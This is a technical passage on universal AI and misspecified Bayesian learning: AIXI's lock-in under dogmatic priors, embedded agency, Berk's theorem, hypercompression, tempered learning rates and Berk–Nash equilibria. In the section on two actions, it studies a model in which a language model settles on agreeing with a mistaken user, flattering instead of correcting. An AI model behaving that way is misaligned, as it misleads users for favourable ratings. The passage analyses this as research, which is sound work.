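*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards that would rule this out. Both use the difference, at each step, between the highest value available from the agent's current situation and the value of its policy. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this difference goes to zero in every environment in the class, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the difference's average over time goes to zero in every environment in the class. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI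 meets the weak standard. Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 and published a fuller treatment in 2013.

Leike's version of the proof uses an environment μ with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1/2. "Explore" begins a detour that gives no reward and then returns the agent to the start. A detour that begins at step t lasts so long that everything after it makes up at most 1/t of the agent's discounted future. Suppose AIXI made infinitely many detours in μ. At the start of a detour at step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, and since its on-policy predictions converge, the value it expects would also have to approach zero.

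But the expected value can't approach zero. Because μ is deterministic and predicts every observation correctly, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. Staying is worth 1/2 under μ, so the expected value of AIXI's best policy is always at least w/2. If w were 0.001, this bound would be 0.0005, whereas the true value of a detour that begins at step 10,000 is at most 0.0001. AIXI must therefore stop exploring μ at some point.

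A second environment matches μ until AIXI has made its last detour, after which "explore" gives a reward of 1 at every step. This environment is also computable, so AIXI gave it positive probability from the start. AIXI sees the same observations in both environments, so it keeps staying and receives 1/2 when it could receive 1. Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. The proof works for any prior that gives every computable environment positive weight, so choosing the prior more carefully does not avoid the effect.

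Part of the difficulty is the standard itself. Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable policy meets even the weak version, because for any such policy there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy picks. Some uncomputable agents, however, succeed where AIXI fails. Lattimore and Hutter add exploration to construct one that is weakly optimal in deterministic environments with ordinary geometric discounting. They also prove that no policy is strongly optimal, but Leike points out that this holds only for policies that never randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard if it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

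An agent can meet the standard and still do badly, since an agent in a trap, where no action yields any reward, counts as optimal. AIXI's failure to meet the standard is still informative, because a better policy remains available when it fails.

### The dogmatic prior

In Orseau's proof, AIXI may explore for a long time before it stops. Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which it need not explore at all. They take any computable policy π, however poor, and a small tolerance ε, such as 0.01, and define an environment ν. As long as every action has followed π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ. From the first deviation onwards, every reward is 0. This environment belongs to AIXI's class because a program can check the actions against π and approximate ξ.

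The *dogmatic prior* combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every environment keeps at least 0.005 times its previous weight, so its weight stays positive. The new weights add up to 0.505. The definition of a universal prior allows a total below 1, and Bayes' rule rescales the weights.

Suppose the agent has obeyed π throughout some history h. Both parts of the mixture gave h the same probability, so ν(h) = ξ(h), and the posterior weight of ν is

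½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, the weight of ν is 0.9901 and the ordinary mixture has the remaining 0.0099. The history cancels out of the formula, so the weight of ν never falls as long as the agent obeys.

If the agent now deviates from π, its expected value is 0 under ν and at most 1, the maximum, under ξ. The expected value of deviating is therefore at most 0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099. Obeying π has the same value under ν and ξ, and as long as that value is above 0.01, obeying is the only optimal action.

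The loss can be almost total. If π earns 0.02 per step and another policy would earn 1, the agent's estimate of π's value converges to 0.02. As long as the estimate never drops to 0.01 on the way, the agent follows π forever and gives up 98 per cent of the available reward. In Leike and Hutter's example, the task is to predict bits and π gets every third one right. AIXI then earns 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would average by guessing at random.

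This is incomplete learning rather than misspecification, because the true environment may be in the model class with positive prior probability. For any true environment, consider a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy π but gives no reward after a deviation. In the terms of Slivkins and colleagues, this copy is a decoy. If π yields any reward, it is optimal in the copy, and the agent can't distinguish the copy from the original using data from π. AIXI's class contains such a copy for every computable environment and every computable policy, so broadening the class has added decoys along with the truth.

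Leike extends the construction by moving most of each environment's weight to its own copy, and concludes that Bayesian agents in general are vulnerable if their class contains environments from which they cannot recover. A narrower class can help. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in finite-state environments where it can always return to any state, if it looks further ahead as time passes. An agent with a fixed discount factor does not look further ahead over time, and Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can lock it in even in these environments.

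### Optimal relative to which prior?

AIXI's defenders can reply that it does exactly what its definition requires, which is to maximize expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the prior's weights. This average already determines how much exploration is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee good performance in each environment separately. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats universal AI as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

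The reply is right that no agent can succeed in every environment. Leike describes two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action A leads to a reward of 1 forever and action B to 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it will get 0 forever in one of the two environments.

Even refusing to explore can be sensible. Suppose the current policy gives a reward of 0.5 and an alternative gives 0.6, except that with probability p the alternative leads to 0 forever. The agent should stay with the current policy if 0.6 × (1 − p) is less than 0.5, that is, if p is above 1/6. An engineer who saw a one-in-six chance that a new setting would destroy a plant would also leave the setting alone. But if the current policy produces no evidence about the danger, p stays at its prior value, so the case for not exploring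 depends on having good reasons for the prior.

The objection is that nobody has found a prior that everyone should accept. This matters little for prediction, because changing the programming language that defines a universal prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can have no such guarantee. They measure an agent's performance by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior, which Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a definition of intelligence. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses a different universal prior from the one that sets the weights. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the weights come from a suitably chosen universal prior.

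A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This weaker criterion does not help either, because every policy meets it, including AIXI. If two policies first differ after a certain history, some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes the second's.

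The dogmatic prior is arguably contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural. In an ordinary programming language, the copy that penalises deviation usually needs a longer program than the original, because it must also describe π. If it needs 20 more bits, the copy gets about a millionth of the original's weight. A program of similar length could also give a reward of 1 forever for deviating, which would encourage exploration. The construction does not show that AIXI would get stuck this badly under an ordinary prior, though the penalty takes the fewest bits to describe when π is simple, such as always taking the same action.

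Defining an "unnatural" universal computer has proved difficult. In 2010, Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to accept a computer only if it can run a reference computer's programs with little extra program length. The computer behind the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits, so it would pass most such limits. Leike and Hutter add that this rule only moves the problem to the choice of the reference computer.

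The defence succeeds against the charge that AIXI acts irrationally, but it guarantees only subjective optimality, so it gives little assurance to an outsider who must decide whether to rely on such an agent. Agreement on a prior would determine how much weight the bad cases deserve, but Orseau's result implies that some would remain.

### A world that contains the agent

So far the true environment has been in the model class, but a real agent's environment usually is not. For example, AIXI's class contains computable environments, but AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI or a similar agent can lie outside the class. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. A real agent runs on hardware that its own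 actions and other events can change. Demski and Garrabrant gave this situation its usual name, *embedded agency*, in 2019.

Finite agents face a similar limit because of their size. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, model an agent as a finite machine running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple local rules can carry out any calculation. The environment always has more capacity than the agent inside it, even if the agent is enlarged. They also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal under an objective they define, which rewards continual adaptation. The proof does not cover how much ordinary reward an agent loses because its model is too small.

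A Bayesian agent learns to predict other agents if its prior gives positive probability to their actual policies, a condition that Kalai and Lehrer called a *grain of truth* in 1993. This condition is hard to satisfy because each agent's policy depends on its predictions of the others, whose policies depend on their predictions of it.

Suppose two drivers choose between roads A and B every day, and each earns 1 if the other takes a different road and 0 otherwise. Each assumes that the other takes A with some fixed but unknown probability, and starts with an estimate of 0.4, weighted as if it came from 2.5 past observations. Road A looks emptier, so both take it. The estimate rises to 0.57, and the next day both take B. It falls to 0.44, and both return to A. They take the same road every day, although each always expects at least an even chance of having the road alone. Neither driver's model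 class contains the truth, which is that the other driver is also learning and switching roads. If one of them took A every day, the other would move to B after the first day.

### What recent theory repairs

The most direct fix is to make the agent predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that applies a universal prior to the full sequence of actions and observations. They prove that some action sequences prevent it from learning even an environment whose reward equals the last action, 0 or 1. Rescaling the predictions at each step to sum to one lets the agent learn to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. The negative result assumes the worst possible actions, and it remains open whether the agent's own policy would ever produce them.

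A more complete solution uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the device itself. If giving a definite answer would make that answer false, the oracle answers at random. Randomness helps in the case of the two drivers because, if each takes A with probability 1/2, both can predict this correctly, and they meet on half the days, as they expect.

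Leike's thesis uses reflective oracles to build a large class of policies that contains a grain of truth. Its agents use Thompson sampling, acting on a model drawn at random from the posterior. They come close to a Nash equilibrium, so no agent could gain much by changing only its own policy. Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness. A program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit, but the agent still needs unbounded computation.

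A grain of truth ensures that the agent's model class includes the true environment, but it does not prevent lock-in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each including the agent itself. With reflective oracles, these agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, and their predictions converge to the truth along the path they follow. Their behaviour approaches what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, as AIXI's can. Embedding also changes which choices are good, because an agent's own action becomes evidence about what similar agents will do.

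*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) adds the missing exploration with AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to predict the total discounted reward that will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but picks one at random with a small fixed probability τ. If the mixture contains a grain of truth, AIQI's value eventually stays within a chosen margin of the best available value.

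The proof depends on the random actions. On-policy convergence covers only events that the agent's behaviour makes possible, and under AIQI every finite sequence of actions has positive probability, so the agent can't remain wrong about alternatives within its planning range. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Kim and Lee's conditions allow at most one random choice in a thousand. However, the guarantee provides no useful bound on how long convergence takes. In this case the proof uses a horizon of about 40 steps, and with two available actions its lower bound on the probability of a particular sequence of 40 actions is roughly 10⁻¹³².

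Kim and Lee prove that adding random exploration also makes Self-AIXI nearly optimal, without the unjustified assumptions that the original proof needed. Self-AIXI is an agent from 2023 that learns a model of its own policy as well as of its environment. The result suggests that exploration prevents the lock-in, whether or not the agent models its environment. Exploration does not protect the agent from traps, and a random action may lead it into one.

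AIQI can also do worse than AIXI when another policy generates the data. If that policy explores enough, AIXI can learn from the data to act optimally, provided that some agent can do so in every environment in the class. AIQI may instead learn how much reward the other policy gets after each action, and choose badly as a result. Its guarantee therefore does not cover an agent that learns from another policy's data.

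Reflective oracles are the known way to give these agents a grain of truth without restricting them to a narrow class of models, but no physical computer can implement one exactly. Some researchers therefore drop the grain-of-truth requirement. Infra-Bayesianism, for example, replaces the single prior with sets of probability distributions. An ordinary Bayesian agent on real hardware has to learn with a class of models that excludes the truth, so its beliefs depend on which of the wrong models fits its data best.

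## What a wrong model learns from fixed data

We first work out what such an agent comes to believe when its actions don't affect what it observes, as with a gardener who records daily rainfall. Its observations are independent draws from one true distribution Q. The agent never runs out of data, so any lasting error comes from its model class or its prior.

### Measuring the fit

Let q(y) be the true probability of an outcome y, and q_θ(y) its probability under model θ. The KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, is

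KL(Q‖Q_θ) = E_Q[log(q(Y)/q_θ(Y))]

where E_Q averages over outcomes drawn from the truth and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the model matches the truth and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and a model that puts the chance of heads at 0.6, it is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) = 0.020.

KL divergence differs from ordinary distance. If an event has a true chance of 0.10, a model that puts it at 0.02 has a divergence of 0.084, while one that puts it at 0.20 has a divergence of only 0.037, even though 0.02 is closer to 0.10. This is because each occurrence of the event counts heavily against a model that gives it a probability near zero. KL divergence also depends on which distribution is the true one. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.5 and the model's is 0.9, the divergence is 0.51, but it falls to 0.37 if the two values are swapped.

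### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a misspecified agent's posterior ends up confined to a particular set of models. If the prior covers the whole class, these are the best-fitting models, meaning those with the lowest KL divergence from the truth.

The proof is short for a finite class. Let θ* be the best-fitting model and θ any model that fits worse. Each outcome multiplies the odds of θ against θ* by q_θ(Y)/q_θ*(Y), so the logarithm of the odds is its starting value plus a sum of independent terms, one per period. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches their expected value, KL(Q‖Q_θ*) − KL(Q‖Q_θ), which is a negative number −ρ because θ fits worse. After t periods, the odds are therefore roughly e^(−ρt) times their starting value.

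A continuous class of models needs two more conditions, which Esponda and Pouzo set out. First, the averages must converge for all parameters at once. This follows if the parameter set is closed and bounded, the likelihoods vary continuously with the parameters, and no model's probabilities differ too much from the true ones. Second, the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the best fit.

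Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a fair coin and an agent that allows only the biases 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The divergences are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511 respectively, so belief settles on 0.6, which has the smallest. If the agent starts with equal probabilities and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds of 0.6 against the runner-up, 0.3, are about 800 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses they are about 10²⁹ to 1, and the agent is practically certain that the bias is 0.6, although the coin is fair. Likewise, the shop with the 54 per cent banner became surer of "poor" because the divergence is smaller for "poor" (0.124) than for "good" (0.171).

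Esponda and Pouzo cite White's 1982 result that maximum-likelihood estimates, which use no prior, converge to the same best fit as Bayesian beliefs.

Now suppose the agent allows only 0.25 and 0.75. Both have a divergence of 0.144, so neither fits better. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.75 by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so from an even start the odds are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference is a random walk with no drift, and with probability one it reaches every integer infinitely often. The agent's belief in 0.75 therefore swings forever between values arbitrarily close to 1 and values arbitrarily close to 0, whatever the prior odds. The example goes back to Berk.

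After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 96 per cent chance that this agent gives one of the two models a probability above 99.8 per cent. Its near-certainty is not evidence that this model fits better than the other, and more tosses can reverse it.

### The best fit as a guide to action

A model can fit the data best and still recommend the wrong action, because KL divergence takes no account of payoffs. Suppose two independent events can happen in each period. The first has a true chance of 0.5 and does not affect the agent's payoff. The second is a failure with a true chance of 0.10 that costs 100, and insurance against it costs 5. The agent sees both events whether or not it insures, and considers two models:

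| | First event | Failure | KL divergence | Expected loss without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 |
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.084 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.223 | 10 |

At even odds, the agent expects to lose 6 per period without insurance, so it insures. It stops insuring once the probability of model 1 passes 5/8. After 50 periods in which the first event happens 25 times and the failure 5 times, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of model 1. From then on, the agent loses an average of 10 per period when it could pay 5 for insurance.

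The failures alone favour model 2 by about 68 to 1, but the first event outweighs them, favouring model 1 by about 70,000 to 1. The agent would choose correctly if it ignored the first event, or if its model class let the two chances vary separately.

One could also change what counts as a good fit. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes general Bayesian updating, a 2016 proposal in which a cumulative loss can replace the log-likelihood, so that the decision problem defines what the agent tries to learn. Over the same 50 periods, acting on model 1 would have produced a total loss of 500 and acting on model 2 a total loss of 250, so an agent that updates this way would come to favour model 2. It can compare the models only because it sees the failures whichever action it takes.

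For some tasks the conflict does not arise. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that in linear regression with normally distributed noise, the member of the model class with the lowest KL divergence also has the lowest squared error and correctly predicts how large that error will be. An agent that cares about squared error should then do well with a wrong model if updating finds the best member.

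### When updating misses the best member

In very large classes it may not, and one reason applies even without misspecification. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, gave fairly natural examples in which a Bayesian with an infinite-dimensional class fails to learn the truth. As Esponda and Pouzo explain, a prior over such a class can put some probability near every distribution and still give none to the models within a small KL divergence of the truth, so the posterior may not concentrate around the truth.

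*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's result to misspecified classes of this size, but it requires conditions on both the complexity of the class and the prior. Without such conditions, an agent can fail to settle on the best member even if it starts out nearly sure of it.

In *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved this for an agent that learns to predict a label, 0 or 1, from a list of binary features. Its class contains infinitely many classifiers, each of which uses the value of one feature as its prediction. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent has to turn these classifiers into probability models, which it does in a standard way by assuming that each classifier errs at some fixed rate regardless of the input.

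Grünwald and Langford use a construction in which one good classifier errs 20 per cent of the time and all the others err, say, 30 per cent of the time. All the bad classifiers are correct on the easy 40 per cent of examples, and each predicts at random on the hard 60 per cent.

After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, the probability that a given bad classifier has labelled every hard one correctly by chance is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. But the list of bad classifiers is infinite, and among the first 2⁶⁰⁰ or so, one has probably made no errors. If the prior declines slowly along the list, that classifier's prior probability is also roughly 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The good classifier has made about 200 errors, and even with the best-fitting error rate it gives the observed labels a probability of only about 2⁻⁷²². The lucky classifier therefore has a higher posterior probability by a factor of around 2¹⁰⁰, although it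 will mislabel 30 per cent of new examples. It makes mistakes as more data arrive, but by then another classifier further down the list has made none.

When the best classifier has an error rate of 0.20, an agent that acts on the single most probable classifier can end up with an error rate arbitrarily close to 0.36. Grünwald and Langford prove that the rate can come close to 0.259 for an agent that averages over the whole posterior, and they suspect it can be as high as the first agent's. These failures can occur with any prior probability below one on the best classifier. That prior would guarantee success if the classifier's probability model were true, so the failure differs from the one Diaconis and Freedman found.

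A simple rule succeeds on the same problem by picking the classifier with the smallest sum of observed error rate and a penalty, √((ln(1/P) + ln m)/2m), where P is the classifier's prior probability and m is the number of examples. If the good classifier has prior probability 1/2, its total after 1,000 examples is about 0.26, compared with about 0.46 for the lucky one. The agent had the information needed to choose well, but lost it by converting the classifiers into wrong probability models and applying Bayes' rule to them.

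Grünwald and Langford say that people use Bayes' rule with wrong models all the time in classification, because they seldom know how the noise depends on the input. This is their reply to a Bayesian who might object that the rule was not designed for wrong models. They concede that their conversion is less standard for classifiers with 0/1 outputs. For decision trees, for example, Bayesians usually allow a separate error rate in each leaf, which avoids the misspecification but makes the class much larger.

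### A regression that should have been easy

Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behaviour in an ordinary regression. Their agent predicts y as a weighted sum of input variables plus noise, and averages over models that use the first k inputs, for k from 0 to 50. In every model, the noise has the same variance everywhere.

In one experiment this is true, and y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus noise with variance 1/40. In the other, each data point has probability 1/2 of having all inputs and y exactly equal to zero. These points look harmless because they lie exactly on the same line. The remaining points follow that line with noise variance 1/20. The average noise variance is still 1/40, and the best member of the class is still the true line with four inputs.

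When the model was right, the agent performed very well. When half the points were zeros, it came to favour models with far too many inputs, predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. It recovered only with very large samples. Allowing 100 inputs delayed recovery much further, but made almost no difference when the model was right. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that with infinitely many inputs the agent would never recover.

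This happens because a mixture of models can fit much better than any one of them. In the coin example with allowed biases 0.25 and 0.75, each model has a divergence of 0.144, but an equal mixture of the two predicts 0.5 and fits perfectly. In the regression, the true distribution has no noise at zero and a lot elsewhere. No single model can reproduce this, but a mixture of complex models with small noise variances can come close. At zero, the uncertain weights on the inputs have no effect, so the forecast is narrow, while elsewhere the models' predictions differ and the forecast is wide. The likelihood therefore favours a posterior spread over models that are individually poor but forecast well together.

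Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. In one run, after about 90 data points, the agent's averaged forecasts had beaten the best single model by more than 30 units of log-likelihood. Under the agent's prior, the chance of such a lead was below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Hypercompression does no harm if the agent only needs forecasts with a good log-likelihood, but it does if the agent needs a good estimate of average y. The averaged forecasts are mixtures that lie outside the model class, where a low KL divergence no longer implies a low squared error.

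This failure can occur only if some mixture of the models fits the data better than every single model in the class, but the existence of such a mixture doesn't guarantee the failure. The class with biases 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 also has mixtures that match a fair coin exactly, yet belief settles on 0.6, because belief in a finite class always settles on the best-fitting model when there is only one.

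Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they deliberately chose a difficult example. The effect is smaller but still occurs when the easy points are only near zero. They also report preliminary work by de Heide that found the effect in temperature records from Seattle airport and air-pollution data from London.

### A lower learning rate

One remedy is to give the data less weight. The agent raises each likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior. Ordinary Bayesian updating has η = 1, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing.

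In the classification example, η = 1/2 changes the good classifier's 2⁻⁷²² to 2⁻³⁶¹. The lucky classifier's prior stays at 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is now the smaller of the two. Bad classifiers that come earlier in the list and make some errors have higher values than the lucky one, but their total is only about 2⁻⁴¹⁰, still below the good classifier's value.

Grünwald and van Ommen give a general reason why this works. For each model θ, multiply the true probability of every outcome by the ratio of the model's probability to the best member's, raised to the power η:

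q(y) × (q_θ(y)/q_θ*(y))^η

If these numbers add up to at most one for every θ, they form a new class of probability models, with any missing probability assigned to an outcome that never occurs. The ratio is 1 for the best member, so the new class contains the truth. Updating the old class at rate η gives the same posterior as ordinary updating of the new one, so the usual theorems for correct models apply. In the example with four allowed biases, the numbers for a bias of 0.3 are 0.25 and 0.875 at η = 1, which add up to 1.125. At η = 0.3 they add up to 0.998, and the sums for the other three biases are also at most one. Learning at rate η is slower by a factor of about 1/η.

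The right η depends on the truth, so the agent has to estimate it. Choosing the η that gives the averaged forecasts the highest likelihood fails, because hypercompression raises that likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen's *SafeBayes* method tries a grid of values. For each one, it goes through the data in order and computes the average score that a single model drawn from the current posterior would get for forecasting the next point. It then picks the η with the best total score. A posterior that puts most of its weight on poor models scores badly even if their mixture predicts well. In the regression with zeros, SafeBayes quickly found the four relevant inputs. It needed about twice as many points as when the model was right, as expected when half the points carry little information.

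Later work has found limits to how well one can choose η. According to *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, Wu and Martin compared several methods in 2023 and found none that uniformly resolves severe misspecification. One popular check simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in Gaussian linear models with known variance, this check gives the same result for every η. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) reports that in large samples η barely affects the averaged predictions, which makes it hard to choose η by their quality.

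The methods also pursue different goals. Some aim to state uncertainty accurately, which a wrong model can fail to do even when its estimates converge to the right value. Suppose an agent estimates an average and assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 1 when it is actually 2. Its 95 per cent intervals then contain the true average only about 67 per cent of the time, and a learning rate of η = 1/4 corrects this. But if the agent also estimates a second average whose noise does have a standard deviation of 1, the same η makes the intervals for that average twice as wide as they should be. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty about all parameters.

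A lower learning rate also doesn't change which model fits best. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that if the ordinary and the slowed posterior both converge, they concentrate on the same models, even in a misspecified class. With η = 1/2, the odds in the insurance example are 32 to 1 after 50 periods instead of a thousand to one, and the agent still goes without insurance. A lower rate can help an agent reach the best fit for its data, but it can't make that model a good guide to action. Once actions affect the data, the best fit also depends on what the agent does.

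## Finding the wrong beliefs that sustain themselves

The agent's actions depend, in turn, on which model it believes. To find the policies such an agent could settle on, we suppose it follows a given policy indefinitely. We work out which models in the class best fit the data from that policy, and then which policy is best for an agent that believes those models. If this is the original policy, the agent has no reason to leave it. Otherwise, the data from the original policy would lead the agent to switch to another, so we rule the original out.

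In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) named the policies that remain. The name combines Berk's theorem, which determines the belief, with Nash equilibrium, which requires optimal behaviour. The search for these policies starts from an assumption about the true environment, as the search for decoys did. But someone unsure of the truth must now also try environments that the agent gives zero probability.

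### Two actions and one wrong assumption

A model from Xu and colleagues shows the procedure at its simplest. In each period, an agent chooses action S or action H and receives a reward of 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. In their application, the agent is a language model responding to a mistaken user. S is agreeing with the user, H is correcting the user, and success is a favourable rating. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.6 for S and 0.9 for H. The agent knows neither probability but assumes they sum to 1, so if S succeeds with probability θ, H succeeds with probability 1 − θ. No value of θ gives both 0.6 and 0.9, so the model class is misspecified.

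If the agent always plays S, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The best fit is θ = 0.6, which implies that H would succeed only 40 per cent of the time, so the agent keeps playing S. If it always plays H, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time and concludes that S would succeed only 10 per cent of the time, so it keeps playing H. Both policies sustain themselves, but an agent that plays S earns an average of 0.3 less per period than one that plays H.

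The agent may also divide its time between the two. Under its assumption, a success of S and a failure of H both have probability θ, so it treats them as the same kind of event. The best-fitting θ is the long-run frequency of that event:

θ* = πp_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

Here π is the share of periods in which the agent plays S, and p_S and p_H are the true chances of success. The agent prefers S if θ* is above 0.5 and H if it is below. In the example, θ* = 0.1 + 0.5π, which equals 0.5 at π = 0.8. An agent that has played S in more than 80 per cent of periods therefore prefers S, and one that has played S in fewer prefers H. At exactly 80 per cent the agent is indifferent, so playing S 80 per cent of the time and H the rest also sustains itself.

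Other true chances of success give four regions, apart from the borderline cases in which one of them is exactly 0.5:

| True chances of success | Policies that sustain themselves |
|---|---|
| S above 0.5, H below 0.5 | Always S |
| H above 0.5, S below 0.5 | Always H |
| Both above 0.5 | Always S, always H, and one mixture |
| Both below 0.5 | One mixture only |

In the last region, playing either action makes the other look better. If S succeeds 20 per cent of the time and H 40 per cent, an agent that always plays S concludes that H would succeed 80 per cent of the time, and one that always plays H concludes that S would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues describe this as a cycle without an equilibrium, but they count only policies that always take the same action. If the agent plays S in a quarter of periods, θ* is 0.5 and the agent has no reason to change how often it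 plays each action.

An agent that knew each action's chance of success would play H whenever H succeeds more often than S. For the misspecified agent, H is the only equilibrium if H succeeds more than half the time and S less than half. Xu and colleagues conclude that flattery must fail more often than it succeeds, and that rewarding it less than honesty is not enough.

But the threshold of one half comes from the particular error in the model. Suppose the agent assumes that the two chances sum to k. If it always plays S, it infers that H succeeds with probability k − 0.6, so it keeps playing S only if 0.6 is more than k/2. Similarly, it keeps playing H only if 0.9 is more than k/2. Always playing H is therefore the only equilibrium for any assumed sum between 1.2 and 1.8. Only 1.5 is correct, but a model with another sum in this range can be good enough because its error does not change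 which action looks better.

### The formal definition

Esponda and Pouzo state the definition for a single agent in their 2026 chapter. Let σ give the share of periods in which the agent takes each action, and let K(θ, a) be the KL divergence of model θ from the truth when the agent takes action a. Then σ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief μ over the models that meets two conditions:

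- **Optimality:** every action that σ uses has the highest expected payoff under μ.
- **Best fit:** every model that μ considers possible minimises the average of K(θ, a), where σ(a) is the weight on action a.

Actions that the agent never takes have zero weight, so their outcomes do not constrain the belief. The agent's beliefs about those actions depend only on what the class allows it to infer from the actions it does take. The 2016 definition also covers games, where the data a player fits depend on the other players' strategies too.

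Esponda and Pouzo proved in 2016 that at least one equilibrium exists if the sets of actions and outcomes are finite and the class of models meets some mild conditions. The equilibrium may have to be a mixture of actions, as in a pricing example they adapted from Nyarko (1991). A seller can charge 2 or 10, and sells on average 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes that average sales are α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true averages require α = 42 and β = 4, which are outside those ranges.

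If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is α = 40 and β = 3, which correctly predicts 34 sales at that price and predicts 10 sales at a price of 10. The seller therefore expects revenue of 100 from charging 10, more than the 68 it earns from charging 2, so it raises its price. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line correctly predicts 2 sales at that price and predicts at least 26.8 at a price of 2. The seller then expects revenue of at least 53.6 from charging 2, more than the 20 it earns from charging 10, so it lowers its price back to 2.

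The only equilibrium is to charge 10 in one period out of 36. The best fit is then α = 40 and β = 10/3, so the seller expects either price to bring in 66.7. The seller need not randomise, since σ can describe how often it charges each price as it switches between them.

The definition assumes that the agent maximises its immediate payoff, but the procedure also finds every place where a patient agent could settle, provided that all the models the agent still believes make the same predictions about the actions it takes. The agent then can't learn anything from those actions, but it might learn from others. If it prefers its current actions anyway, it would also prefer them if it ignored the value of information. The procedure may also find some places that a patient agent would leave.

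### Wrong about untried actions, or about the data too

If the model class contains the truth, the lowest possible divergence is zero, so the best-fitting models predict the agent's data exactly. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk–Nash equilibrium is then also a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent can be wrong only about actions it hasn't tried. If the data also leave only one prediction for every action, including untried ones, the agent behaves optimally.

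An agent with a misspecified class can also be wrong only about untried actions. The one that always plays S correctly predicts a success rate of 60 per cent and is mistaken only about H. If something forced it to play H in one period out of ten, its best fit would move only from 0.6 to 0.55. It would then predict success rates of 55 per cent for S and 45 per cent for H, and would still prefer S despite seeing rates of 60 and 90 per cent. An agent that could learn the two chances separately would find out that H succeeds 90 per cent of the time and switch to it. The misspecified agent's preference changes only if it has to play H more than a fifth of the time.

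In other equilibria, the agent mispredicts data that its own behaviour produces. The seller in the pricing problem expects average sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, but the actual averages are 34 and 2. Its forecast of average revenue across all periods is still exactly right, at 66.7, so it would see no error if it checked only that average.

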